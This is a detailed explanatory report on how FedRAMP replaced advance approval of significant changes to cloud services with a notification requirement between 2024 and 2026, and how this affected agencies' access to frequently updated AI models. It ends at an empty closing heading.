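# FedRAMP's significant change rules and frequent AI model updates

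## How FedRAMP approved changes to cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), run by the General Services Administration (GSA), sets security requirements for the cloud services that US federal agencies use. A cloud service is software or computing capacity that a company operates and customers reach over a network. Agencies get email, document editing and, more recently, AI models this way. For years, a company with an approved service needed permission before making any change that mattered for security. Between 2024 and 2026, FedRAMP replaced the permission requirement with a notification requirement for most changes. This directly affects companies that often replace the AI models behind their services.

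The programme exists so that agencies can share security reviews. A company goes through one review against common requirements, and other agencies reuse the results. In its review of the 2025 fiscal year, FedRAMP (2025) counted only slightly more than 350 services that had completed the process in the programme's first 13 years.

### Roles and terms

The provider, the company that runs the service, has to keep its security controls working. These are the safeguards (access rules, encryption, logging, backups) described in its security plan. At each agency, an authorizing official decides whether the agency can accept the risk of using the service, and can withdraw that acceptance later. An independent assessor, usually an outside firm hired by the provider, tests the controls at the start and then every year. Older documents use the term "third party assessment organization", or 3PAO, for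 such a firm. Under the *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (FedRAMP, November 2025), an official may also accept an agency's own verification team as the assessor.

In 2026, FedRAMP authorization was renamed FedRAMP certification, and classes B, C and D replaced the Low, Moderate and High labels, which graded services by the harm a security failure could cause. Services can be certified through Rev5, the older route, which relies on documented controls, or through 20x, which FedRAMP began in 2025 and which relies on automated evidence. The approval procedure for changes is part of Rev5.

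An authorization is based on the system as it stood when the assessor tested it. Once the provider patches its servers or adds a feature, it is running a slightly different system from the one the official accepted. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the security standards that agencies follow, calls this kind of acceptance "point-in-time" authorization in its December 2018 guide, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*. The alternative is ongoing authorization, in which the official keeps receiving information about the system and deciding whether the risk is still acceptable.

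FedRAMP's monitoring partly followed the second model. Every month, providers sent agencies an inventory and a list of known weaknesses. But a monthly report arrives after changes have been made, and some changes are large enough to invalidate the official's reasons for accepting the service, so FedRAMP needed a way to identify those changes.

### What counts as a significant change

NIST defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Posture means, roughly, the state of a system's protections and its remaining risks. NIST's examples include a new operating system, a new hardware platform, altered encryption and a different way of processing personal information, but NIST counts these as significant only when they are likely to affect that posture.

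The definition does not cover a service's usefulness or the quality of its output. A translation tool could become much worse at translating without undergoing a significant change as defined, while a new encryption library that no user would notice might qualify as one. Because the definition includes the word "likely", somebody has to predict the effect of a change before it happens, and NIST leaves each organization to set its own criteria for doing so.

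FedRAMP set its criteria mainly by example. In its *Significant Change Policies and Procedures*, FedRAMP (2018) listed changes that would probably count:

- technology new to the environment, such as an operating system the provider had not run before
- a new external service in support of the cloud service, such as a ticketing or monitoring system
- the removal of components or of part of the offering
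- added, removed or altered security controls
- a new data centre, or a new connection to another system

The list also included new virtual servers and new code releases. Read literally, it would have covered most of what a cloud company does in a week, but other passages of the policy narrowed it. A change that was "more of the same" was probably not significant, and neither was routine patching. Every code release needed a security analysis, but the release counted as a significant change only if the analysis showed harm to the system's security. When in doubt, the provider was to ask the authorizing official, who made the final decision.

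By the time of the 2025 playbook, FedRAMP had sorted changes into three types. Routine recurring changes, such as regular maintenance, needed no approval. Adaptive changes (typical larger improvements) and transformative changes (rare, major ones) still needed it.

### The request, step by step

Cloud providers sought approval for changes through the Significant Change Request. FedRAMP wrote the 2018 version of this procedure for services under the Joint Authorization Board, a panel of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA, and invited everyone else to use it. The 2025 version replaced the board with agency officials but kept the main steps. Those steps are still on FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* page, which FedRAMP marked as legacy material on 24 June 2026. Since February 2026, providers have had the option of notifying agencies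 instead of requesting approval, as FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced.

Suppose a provider has an authorized service in which agency staff write and store documents. The provider wants to add a button that drafts text using an AI model that runs on another company's servers.

**Impact analysis.** The provider assesses how the change would affect security and meets the authorizing official to discuss it. Here, the button would send text from agency documents to a second company. It is a new feature that adds a new external service and a new connection, and all three are on the 2018 list. If the provider and the official had agreed that the change was routine, the provider could have made it and continued its monthly reports.

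To request a significant change, a provider filled in a form that FedRAMP (2018) issued alongside the policy. The provider ticked one or more of twelve types of change, listed the components and controls affected, and described how someone would check them. The assessor had to sign the form to confirm that it was accurate. For a change to the service offered, the provider also had to name the customers who wanted it, even though usefulness had no bearing on whether a change was significant. FedRAMP suggested pending government contracts or a place in a Gartner "Magic Quadrant", a commercial ranking of technology vendors, as evidence of demand. It later dropped the form and asked for ten items of information instead, including the reason for the change, its effect on customers, a timeline and the impact analysis.

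To write the test plan, the assessor read the request and decided which controls needed testing. For new technology, the 2018 policy required the assessor to sort the controls into groups. If the drafting button was meant to use the service's existing sign-in system, the assessor checked that it did. Protections that worked differently for the new component, such as encryption on the link to the model company, needed their own tests. If a control did not apply, the assessor had to explain why in writing.

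**Notice and approval.** The provider had to get the request to the official at least 30 days before the change, and the test plan was also submitted for review. FedRAMP said the 30 days were meant to leave time for the assessor's work. The rule set no deadline for the official. Under the 2018 policy, the board's reviewers had to work within "required timeframes", but the policy did not specify their length. The steps in the 2025 playbook set no time limit for the agency's answer.

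**Deployment and testing.** After approval, the provider installed the change. Under the 2018 policy, it was to do so in a way that let the assessor measure security as if the change were in full operation, before it was. At this point, the drafting button might have worked only for test accounts. The assessor then ran the tests, wrote a report and briefed the official.

After reading the report, the official either accepted the change or told the provider to fix the problems or restore the previous version. The official could attach conditions to an accepted change, and these went onto the provider's running list of weaknesses and repair dates. The official decided twice, first on a plan and then on test results. Both decisions depended on whether the controls still worked, not on how well the button drafted letters.

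Some changes could go through a lighter process. For a small adaptive change, an official could accept a signed letter from the assessor instead of the full test plan and report. The 2018 policy also let providers that launched two or three features a month apply for a special track. The assessor first examined two features of the same kind, one after the other. If the board approved, later features of that kind needed only the assessor's attestation, with evidence to follow at the next annual assessment. Features qualified only if they left the existing architecture and controls unchanged. A drafting tool that ran entirely on the provider's authorized systems might have qualified, but one that sent text to an outside company almost certainly would not have.

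### Penalties for skipping approval

If a provider failed to submit a required change request, the agency could suspend or revoke its authorization, according to Sheppard Mullin's *FedRAMP 20x* (2025), a law firm's summary of the rules as of that May. Suspension was temporary, while revocation meant that the agency moved its data to another service.

In practice, a corrective action plan usually came before suspension or revocation. FedRAMP recommended that agencies require at least this plan when a provider failed to report a change or gave less than 30 days' notice of a planned one. In the plan, the provider analysed the cause of the failure and committed to fixing it by a set date. If the provider did not carry out the plan, suspension or revocation could follow, and in severe cases an official could escalate at once. For emergency changes, the recommended penalty applied only when notice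 came more than five days afterwards. Agencies could choose which of these triggers to adopt, so the same lapse might bring a harsher penalty at one agency than at another.

### How long approval took

The rules set a minimum of 30 days for a planned change. Approval usually took longer, but it is unclear how much longer because the published figures are estimates from interested parties.

The most quoted figure for approving a change is 4 to 12 months. It appears in the Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on Draft Memorandum on Modernizing the Federal Risk Authorization Management Program* (2023), a letter from a trade association of companies that sell to the government. The Business Software Alliance, a software industry group, had given the same range two days earlier in a comment that FedRAMP later quoted. Both groups also said that reviewing a new product takes 12 to 18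 months. Because both ranges match and were published so close together, they seem more likely to come from one shared estimate than from two independent findings, and the coalition does not explain how the estimate was made. Ignyte, a company that sells FedRAMP compliance services, says a change request takes three to four months.

FedRAMP's review of the 2025 fiscal year reports that first-time authorizations had been taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. It gives no figure for change requests, stating only that they had created bottlenecks across the government. A wait of several months is still plausible, because each request required a test plan, the official's review, the tests and a second review, and a provider without an assessor under contract had to hire one first. But nobody seems to have published a median or a breakdown by type of change, and the 12-month end of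 the range may describe only the worst cases.

### One service, many agencies

Besides the length of each review, providers faced the difficulty that a cloud service normally has several agencies as customers, all using the same software. A provider cannot easily give the drafting button to one agency but not another unless it builds a switch for each customer or maintains separate versions. If one agency has not approved the change, the simplest course is to hold it back from everyone.

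Responsibility for approving changes was also spread across agencies. FedRAMP lacked the staff to monitor every Rev5 service, so each agency had to oversee its own use, and the agency that first authorized a service had no duty to monitor it for later ones. Yet in a draft standard of April 2025, FedRAMP described a long-standing presumption that a "lead agency" would approve significant changes. One slow agency could delay a change for the others, whether every agency had to approve it or the rest waited for a lead agency. FedRAMP blamed "a few overburdened agency security teams" for holding up reviews.

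The playbook offered agencies two ways to decide together. They could let a few voting members decide, ideally two or more, or they could agree on a comment period (FedRAMP suggested two weeks) after which silence counted as approval. Either method would have shortened the wait considerably where agencies used it. Neither helped much when a provider added a feature to attract new customers, because its current agencies might not spend time reviewing a change that didn't interest them. If none of them wanted the drafting button, the provider had to find an agency that did and that would review the request and issue an authorization covering the larger service.

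## Why frequent model releases clashed with advance approval

AI developers release new models every few months, and sometimes much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, two days after GPT-5.3 Instant, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks* (2026). If a provider needs several months to get a new model approved, the model may already have a successor by the time agencies can use it.

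The argument against advance approval for AI services has four steps:

1. AI companies release new models every few months or faster.
2. Putting a new model behind an authorized service may count as a significant change.
3. Approval of a significant change takes weeks or months.
4. Agencies therefore use older models, or providers build separate government versions that fall behind the commercial ones.

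New models arrive quickly, even in the clouds that companies run specifically for government. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several companies' models through Amazon Bedrock, and it has a separate government region, AWS GovCloud. It added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to that region in the second half of June 2026, according to an AWS newsletter (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 followed in July, according to AWSInsider's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 Becomes Available in AWS GovCloud* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026). If each model had needed a four-month review, the third review would have started before the first had finished.

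Vendors also retire models quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached GovCloud on 10 July 2025, according to AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2025). That October, AWS gave the model "legacy" status on Bedrock and told customers to move to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before 28 April 2026. If the same deadline applied in GovCloud, an agency that adopted the model on 10 July had less than ten months to use it. A change request at the top of the trade groups' 4-to-12-month range would have taken longer.

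Not every new model may have counted as a significant change. Under FedRAMP's 2018 list, switching to a model on another company's servers probably counted, because it added an external service. A newer version of the same model, running on servers the authorization already covered, might have passed as "more of the same". AWS seems to treat models as more than ordinary features. It counts generally available features of a certified service as in scope unless it excludes them, and has them tested at the next assessment. But AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* lists each model's FedRAMP status separately, with one column for its commercial regions and another for GovCloud.

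Slow approval also gave providers a reason to build separate government versions, because they could then update the commercial product immediately and the government version later. The Coalition for Government Procurement said in 2023 that this created a "de facto forked codebase", which cost more to run and gave agencies an inferior product. It noted that software companies often issue updates every week. FedRAMP agreed that separate versions were worse and more expensive, and reported that nearly every service it authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was government-focused. However, it blamed its requirements as a whole, so change requests were only part of the cause.

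### Who made the argument

Government officials mostly complained about slow changes to cloud software in general. In July 2024, Eric Mill, GSA's executive director for cloud security, said that FedRAMP and its customers had "long-standing concerns" about the change request process, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. He was promoting a pilot that would drop advance approval for individual changes.

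By April 2025, FedRAMP was calling the procedure a "devastating bottleneck". Its draft standard said change requests slowed the adoption of new technology, raised costs, encouraged separate government versions and discouraged agencies from sponsoring new services. It also said the requests made services less secure by obstructing improvements. But routine patching never required approval, so any harm to security would have come from delays to larger improvements, such as a new sign-in system. FedRAMP gave no figures for such delays. In a July progress post, FedRAMP (2025) said notification would remove "one of the largest barriers for government access to technology".

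None of these statements singled out AI. FedRAMP came closest in its review of fiscal 2025, when it said that change requests had held up "emerging technology and new features". GSA (2025) addressed AI directly in August 2025, when it announced that FedRAMP would prioritize conversational AI services seeking their first authorization, after an urgent request from the council of federal chief information officers. The announcement did not cover what would happen when those services changed models. Before the reform, GSA and FedRAMP do not seem to have publicly connected the change procedure to model updates.

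David Appel, AWS's vice president for US federal business, predicted in *Reinventing FedRAMP in the Age of AI* that notification would let providers "rapidly deploy AI updates and improvements without lengthy approval processes". He also expected it to narrow the gap between commercial and government products. AWS stood to benefit, and Appel did not say how long its own model updates had waited for approval.

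In FedScoop's spring 2025 article *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government’s AI age?*, Peter Guerra, who runs Oracle's government data and AI business, said Oracle kept adding AI services to its commercial cloud while earlier ones waited for FedRAMP. He said some were ready for government use apart from that review. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, complained to FedScoop that submissions went into an "unknown black box" and that it was unclear who was responsible for moving them along. Both men were describing FedRAMP reviews in general. Guerra's example is more relevant because Oracle already had authorized services, but adding a new AI service is a larger step than replacing the model in an existing one.

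OpenAI's submission on the White House's AI Action Plan offers limited support. Christopher Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, wrote that FedRAMP took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial security reviews, and that there was "no clear evidence of additional protection" for government data. The trade groups gave the same 12-to-18-month range for reviewing a new product. The Business Software Alliance represents OpenAI, so the figure may have the same origin.

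Lehane's remedies also concerned initial authorization. He proposed a faster route for companies that met certain criteria, such as a recent external penetration test and a model ranked in the top 20 on a recognized benchmark. He also wanted agencies to be able to try AI services on real data under a temporary waiver, which he thought could give them access roughly 12 months sooner. He did not discuss changes to services that were already authorized.

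### How long agencies waited for new models

Vendors' announcements allow a rough check of this argument. The table below shows the time between a model's public release and the announcement that it had FedRAMP High approval in a vendor's government cloud.

Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service within the FedRAMP High* (2024) gives the approval date for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, and Azure Government is the company's separate government cloud. The dates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) and *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025). AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports the approval of GPT-5.4.

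| Model | Public release | Approval announced | Government cloud | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 12 August 2024 | Azure Government | 17 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12 August 2024 | Azure Government | 3 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 23 May 2025 | AWS GovCloud | 11 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 10 July 2025 | AWS GovCloud | 4.5 months |
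| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 25 June 2026 | AWS GovCloud | just under 4 months |

Agencies got some models late. AWS announced approval of Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the lags between release and approval range from three to 17 months, and the shortest and longest come from the same approval. When Microsoft brought Azure OpenAI into Azure Government's authorization, GPT-4 was 17 months old and GPT-4o was three months old, so how slow that review looks depends on which model is used to measure it.

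### Other causes of delay

The GPT-4 lag is the time a whole service took to reach a separate cloud, Azure Government. According to Microsoft (2023), Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4, had FedRAMP High approval in its commercial cloud by 1 August 2023. Agencies that could use the commercial cloud therefore had approved access to GPT-4 less than five months after its release. Only agencies that needed Azure Government had to wait another year.

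Adding new models to separate government clouds takes time. According to AWS, models in GovCloud run on isolated infrastructure in the United States that only US citizens operate. A vendor has to install a model on this hardware before agencies can use it there, whatever FedRAMP decides. AWS took more than four months to bring Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GovCloud, where it became available on 31 October 2024, according to AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku models are now available* (2024).

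That still leaves almost seven months before approval, which is the best evidence in the table against the old procedure. Bedrock had held FedRAMP High authorization in GovCloud since 1 August 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock achieves FedRAMP High authorization* (2024), so the wait was not for the service's first authorization. The model was also already running in that region, so a shortage of hardware does not explain the delay.

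FedRAMP may not account for all seven months. AWS announced the FedRAMP approval together with clearance at the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive military data. FedScoop's *Claude, Llama can now be used with highly sensitive data* describes that clearance as a separate process. AWS also announced three other models and several Bedrock features at the same time, so it may have held Claude 3.5 Sonnet back to submit everything together. The seven months can't be divided among these causes without the dates on which AWS submitted its requests.

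A business contract caused much of the delay for GPT-5.4. AWS began offering the model only after OpenAI and Microsoft ended an exclusivity agreement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*. The model was in GovCloud by the second half of May 2026, according to another AWS newsletter, and the approval came about four to six weeks later. By then, commercial Bedrock customers could also use the newer GPT-5.5, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). FedRAMP had let providers choose notification instead of advance approval since February, so AWS may not have needed advance approval for GPT-5.4.

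AWS was also getting faster before that option existed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to commercial Bedrock in late September 2025 and to GovCloud on 10 November, according to AWS (2025). That took about six weeks, compared with more than four months for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The six weeks end when AWS offered the model in GovCloud, which could be well before FedRAMP approval, but the shorter gap suggests that AWS's own preparations had accounted for a good part of the earlier delays.

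### The case for advance approval

Federal law holds each agency responsible for its own cybersecurity, even when a company runs the software, so the agency bears the risk when a provider changes a service. Under advance approval, the authorizing official could refuse a change before any agency data reached the new component, but with notification afterwards, the official learns of the change once it is running. Under FedRAMP's April 2025 draft, agencies were to raise concerns about adaptive changes in writing after the changes were made.

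Suppose the provider of the document service moves its drafting button to another company's model, treats this as an adaptive change and tells agencies within two weeks. An official who distrusts the new company can object, but staff may already have sent that company two weeks of documents. The official can still withdraw acceptance of the service, but the agency would then lose its document system as well as the button, so an official with a moderate concern would probably tolerate the change. The same official would have had more influence under advance approval, when the provider needed a signature to make the change.

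Incentives are also a concern, because the provider wants the change to go ahead and usually pays the assessor who checks it. FedRAMP argued that assessors were rigorous enough to identify the risks for officials, and that an agency accepting a cloud service should expect the provider to keep improving it. It added that "no single agency should block improvements to shared services" that others might use. An agency waiting for a better model could fairly make the same complaint, but agencies hold different data. One that handles medical records may have good reason to refuse a change that suits an agency drafting press releases. Advance approval protected the more cautious agency but could hold back improvements for the others.

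The value of that protection depends on how often officials stopped a harmful change. Neither FedRAMP nor the trade groups seem to have published counts of rejected requests or of serious problems that officials found in review. If rejections were rare, agencies were accepting long delays for little benefit, unless the prospect of review kept providers from proposing risky changes. The protection also covered only security, so officials had no test results showing whether a new model gave worse answers than the old one.

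The Coalition for Government Procurement, which wanted faster changes, suggested that the government and providers agree on security criteria beforehand, with automated checks during development. Any update that met the criteria could go ahead. For a model update, the criteria might require that the new model run on the same authorized servers under the same access rules, and that no additional company receive agency data. Officials would then decide once for a whole class of updates. A switch to a different company's servers would fail these criteria and still need its own review.

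## How notification replaced approval, 2024 to 2026

FedRAMP's first move away from advance approval was Agile Delivery, a pilot that Eric Mill of GSA promoted in July 2024. MeriTalk reported that FedRAMP planned to work with about 20 providers over the following year. Federal News Network's *FedRAMP modernization continues with 2 new initiatives* reported that officials would oversee how a provider made changes, instead of following what Mill called the "stop and go process" of examining each one.

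The terms of the pilot kept the risk low. New features were opt-in, so an agency that did nothing kept the service it had already accepted. A new feature could not change the system's basic architecture, its types of components (such as databases and operating systems) or the tools that configured, secured and scanned them. It also could not change what customers had to do to use existing features safely. For example, a new reporting screen built on the provider's existing database might have qualified, but a move to a different kind of database would not have.

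For its Agile Delivery Pilot, FedRAMP looked for providers that already had automated configuration management and planned to launch new features before 31 December 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *FedRAMP Unveils Agile Delivery Pilot Program*. FedRAMP planned to choose participants by 16 August. They would assess their own features and also go through an independent review.

FedRAMP does not seem to have published how many providers took part in the pilot or what it found, and the draft rule that followed nine months later cites no results from it. Even good results would have been weak evidence for the draft rule, because the rule let providers make the kinds of changes that the pilot had excluded.

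### The White House memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets technology policy for agencies, issued memorandum M-24-15 later in July 2024. Under the memorandum, FedRAMP "should not incentivize or require" companies to build separate products for government. FedRAMP quoted this line in its draft guidance on changes. OMB reasoned that the government benefits from the investment and rapid development that companies put into their main commercial products.

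OMB also told FedRAMP to develop processes that let providers keep releasing software without "advance Government approval", according to FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* (2025). The processes still had to give the government the information it needed to maintain confidence in the service. OMB had therefore settled the direction of the reform by mid-2024, but it left FedRAMP to decide what agencies would learn and when.

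### From the draft to the current rules

On 24 April 2025, FedRAMP announced that it intended to replace change requests with notifications (FedRAMP, 2025) and published the draft standard as a request for comment, RFC-0007.

FedRAMP based the draft on the argument that an agency accepting a cloud service should expect the provider to keep improving it. It cited OMB and NIST guidance under which an official reauthorizes a system when its risk rises above the accepted level. If ordinary improvements are part of the accepted risk, they don't require reauthorization. An official could object that nobody had described those improvements when the agency accepted the service. FedRAMP answers this objection in its later rules, where it expects officials to account for future changes when they first authorize a service.

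In May 2025 FedRAMP published RFC-0009, draft guidance on sorting changes into types. The draft made the provider "solely responsible" for choosing the type, and a provider that judged a change to be adaptive did not have to consult an assessor. FedRAMP asked the public whether reasonable people could apply the guidance consistently, particularly the phrase "major component or functionality".

Comments on the draft standard closed on 26 May, and comments on the guidance closed on 15 June. FedRAMP published the first requirements, for 20x, on 17 June, according to its website log (FedRAMP, 2026), which left two days to act on the last comments about the guidance.

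The table compares the April 2025 draft with the current rules in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), part of the Consolidated Rules for 2026.

| Subject | April 2025 draft | Consolidated Rules for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an adaptive change | Within 14 calendar days after the change, and at the next monthly meeting | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Notice before a transformative change | 14 calendar days before the first of two monthly meetings about it | 30 business days before starting (initial plans) and 10 business days before (final plans) |
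| Assessor's role before a transformative change | Provider could not proceed without the assessor's agreement | Outside review recommended if the change needs human validation |
| Notice after a transformative change | Within 1 calendar day, and at the next monthly meeting | Within 5 business days after finishing, and within 5 after verification |
| Testing after a transformative change | Assessor had to start within 1 calendar day and was expected to finish within 7 | No fixed deadline |
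| Updated user documentation | Within 3 calendar days | Within 30 business days |
| Agencies that do not want a transformative change | Provider should opt them out automatically where possible | No provision |
| Access to audit records | FedRAMP, agencies and assessors | FedRAMP, on request |

For adaptive changes, the new deadline is almost the same as the old one, because ten business days is two weeks when there are no holidays. The more important difference is that the period now starts when the provider finishes the change. A provider that moves its customers to a new component over two months might not have to tell any of them until two weeks after the last one has moved.

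The wait before a transformative change also stayed about the same. Under the draft, a provider gave two weeks' notice of a meeting and discussed the change again a month later, roughly six weeks in total. The thirty business days now required are also six weeks. That is longer than the 30-day minimum for a change request, but after six weeks the provider can go ahead without waiting for an answer.

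The larger difference is that nobody outside the company now has to agree to a change. The draft replaced the official's approval with the assessor's. The current rules say only that a provider "SHOULD" engage an assessor, and only for security decisions that need human validation. A provider that departs from a "SHOULD" rule still has to consider the consequences and document its decision, under a definition that FedRAMP added in September, according to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026).

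Agencies also lost the ability to decline a change. The pilot had been opt-in, and in December 2025 FedRAMP still required providers to let agencies opt out of transformative changes "whenever feasible". By April 2026, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* (2026) no longer included that requirement. Opt-outs can force a provider to maintain separate versions, which OMB wanted to avoid. But without them, a cautious agency has to negotiate the right to opt out in its own contract, accept the change or stop using the service.

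### How a provider classifies a change

The provider works through five questions in order:

1. Is the change significant? If not, the notification rules do not apply.
2. Would it change the service's certification class? If so, the provider needs a new assessment and cannot use notification.
3. Is it a routine recurring change? If so, the provider makes it without notifying anyone.
4. Is it transformative? If so, the provider gives notice before and after.
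5. If it is none of these, it is adaptive, and the provider gives notice afterwards.

A provider might seek a class change to offer a Class B service for more sensitive work that requires Class C. In December 2025, FedRAMP still sent such changes through the old request procedure or a full reauthorization, with approval from a lead agency. According to the November 2026 entry in FedRAMP's changelog, a provider must now obtain a new certification to move up a class.

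Routine recurring changes include ordinary maintenance and patching, extra capacity at busy times, updated firewall rules and normal code fixes. They should not need an executive's approval or seriously disrupt the service. Replacing every physical firewall to fix a flaw would not count, because no provider does that regularly. The April 2025 draft excluded routine work from the definition of a significant change. The current rules treat it as a type of significant change, so the provider must evaluate and record it even though agencies are not notified.

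Transformative changes alter a service's risks, need a substantial separate project or require extensive updates to security assessments. Examples include replacing the company that hosts the service, moving from virtual machines to containers (a different way of packaging and running software) and shifting large amounts of agency data between data centres. FedRAMP says a small service may go years without such a change, while the largest cloud companies may make several a year.

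Most other significant changes are adaptive. A provider might swap one managed database for a similar one, install an operating system update known to break other software, or release a feature that took several weeks to build. It has to check afterwards that everything still works and the settings are secure, but its security plans need few changes. FedRAMP's examples for both types now include AI features, which the May 2025 draft guidance did not mention.

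The line between adaptive and transformative depends on words such as "minimal" and "extensive", so competent engineers could disagree about how to classify a large database migration. Under the April 2025 draft, the provider had to choose the more serious type in such cases if it was likely to apply. The current notification rules don't include that requirement. A provider that called the migration adaptive could start at once instead of waiting the six weeks that a transformative change would add.

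### What agencies receive

Every notification has ten required items, some of which apply only in certain cases. The provider identifies the service, the assessor (if there is one) and any related vulnerability. It states the type of change and why it chose that type, describes the change and the reason for it, and explains how the change will affect customers. It also includes a timeline that covers testing, a copy of its impact analysis, and the name and title of the person who approved the change.

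These are nearly the same ten items that FedRAMP required in a request for approval under its November 2025 playbook, so a provider saves little on this part of the paperwork. But it no longer has to wait for an official's signature, and adaptive changes no longer need a separate test plan and report from the assessor. The approver named in the notification is normally the provider's own manager.

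For an adaptive change, the provider sends this information once, with a summary of any new risks. A transformative change takes longer. Suppose a provider wants to move its service to another hosting company. Ignoring holidays, the steps would be:

- **Six weeks before the move starts:** the provider sends its initial plans and a summary of likely effects on security.
- **Two weeks before:** it sends the final plans and updates everything it sent earlier.
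- **Within a week after the move is finished:** it confirms that the work is complete and corrects any details that have changed.
- **Within a week after testing is finished:** it reports new risks or weaknesses and supplies the assessment report, if there is one.
- **Within six weeks after the move is finished:** it updates user guides and similar documents.

The rules set no deadline for finishing the tests, but the provider must state its own timeline in the notification. An agency can therefore identify a long gap in advance and ask about it, although agency data may already be on the new host while testing continues.

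Providers can choose how to deliver notifications. During FedRAMP's trial of the process, most emailed their agency customers and uploaded a copy to a secure site. Providers must now keep 12 months of notifications available in both human-readable form and JSON, a format that software can process. An agency with dozens of cloud services could use the JSON version to sort incoming notices automatically. Providers must also list transformative changes in a quarterly report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The firm doesn't mention a similar requirement for adaptive changes.

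Agencies now have less access to the records behind these notices. Providers must keep auditable records of how they classified each change, but they have to show them only to FedRAMP, and only on request. In December 2025 these records were still open to agency customers. The lost access matters most when a provider wrongly treats a change as routine, because no notification goes out and the evidence of the mistake would be in records that agencies have no right to see under these rules. The April 2025 draft also required assessors to tell FedRAMP when a provider misapplied the standard, but the current notification rules do not.

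### Emergencies and corrective action

In an emergency or security incident, a provider can make any significant change, including a transformative one, without advance notice. For example, it could move its service immediately if attackers were exploiting a flaw at its hosting company. Afterwards, it has to notify everyone concerned, supply all the usual materials and complete an appropriate assessment. The exception sets no deadline for this paperwork. The December 2025 version allowed such changes "ONLY if absolutely necessary", but FedRAMP had removed that phrase by April 2026.

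FedRAMP can still require advance approval when a provider has broken the rules. Under a corrective action plan or another kind of agreement, it may require the provider to delay significant changes or submit them for approval. The conditions depend on the agreement, so one provider might need approval only for transformative changes while another needs it for all significant changes. The April 2025 draft named FedRAMP or an authorizing official as the reviewer, but the current rule doesn't specify who would give the approval.

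### The rollout

Notification began with 20x in June 2025. FedRAMP's December 2025 version of the rules already had the deadlines that now apply to adaptive and transformative changes. Those deadlines probably date from the first release, since the version history lists mostly minor edits after June.

Rev5 providers made up nearly all of the programme, but at first FedRAMP let only some of them use notification, in a closed trial. The November 2025 playbook used the new categories but still required advance approval for the rest. For several months, a 20x provider could change a database and tell agencies afterwards, while a Rev5 provider outside the trial needed approval before making the same change.

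FedRAMP made notification generally available to Rev5 providers at the end of February 2026, after the FedRAMP Board, its governing body of federal technology officials, voted to support wide adoption. According to FedRAMP's *Rev5 Balance Improvement Releases*, a provider had to get agreement from all of its active agency customers before switching. A single reluctant agency could therefore keep a provider under the old procedure, which was the same shared-services problem the reform was meant to solve.

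The Consolidated Rules took effect on 4 July 2026 and turned the option into a requirement with a date. These are the deadlines for the notification rules, as given in FedRAMP's *Rev5 Deadlines* and the FedRAMP schedule for 20x:

| Stage | Rev5 | 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Providers may adopt the rules | 4 July 2026 | 4 July 2026 |
| New certifications require them | 1 January 2027 | 4 July 2026 |
| Existing certifications require them | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
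| Grace period ends | 1 June 2027 | First independent assessment started after 1 January 2027 |

The Rev5 deadlines page does not repeat the condition that every agency customer agree. A Rev5 provider that misses the January date needs a corrective action plan to adopt the rules by June. After that, according to FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines*, FedRAMP will revoke its certification with public notice and grant no extensions. A provider that kept asking for permission instead of adopting the rules would therefore eventually lose its place in the programme, though it could regain certification by showing that it follows them.

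FedRAMP is also ending Rev5. According to its *What's Changing in 2026*, it will accept no new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. The current rules expire no later than 31 December 2028, so providers will have to move to a later rulebook by then.

FedRAMP rebuilt its rules website on 3 December 2026 to make more use of machine-readable rules. Its announcement that day concerned Class A, an entry-level certification that is not subject to the change notification rules. The changelog up to 1 December lists no substantive change to those rules since their launch. An October edit only linked two of them to the matching NIST controls.

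### How many providers have switched

In February, FedRAMP set a goal of having a majority of Rev5 providers use notification by the end of 2026. It does not seem to have published a count since. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 certified services responded to a test of their security contacts in July and 10 failed it. A majority of those 662 services would be roughly 330, though the goal counts providers, some of which run several services.

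FedRAMP (2026) announced in November that it would ask providers how far they had moved to its new rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which became urgent after a government-wide security directive. It has announced no similar survey for change notifications. A count of providers that had adopted the notification rules before January 2027 would be especially useful, because adoption was still voluntary and, at least at first, required every agency customer's consent. Later figures will mainly show how many providers met a deadline.

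## How the rules treat an AI model update

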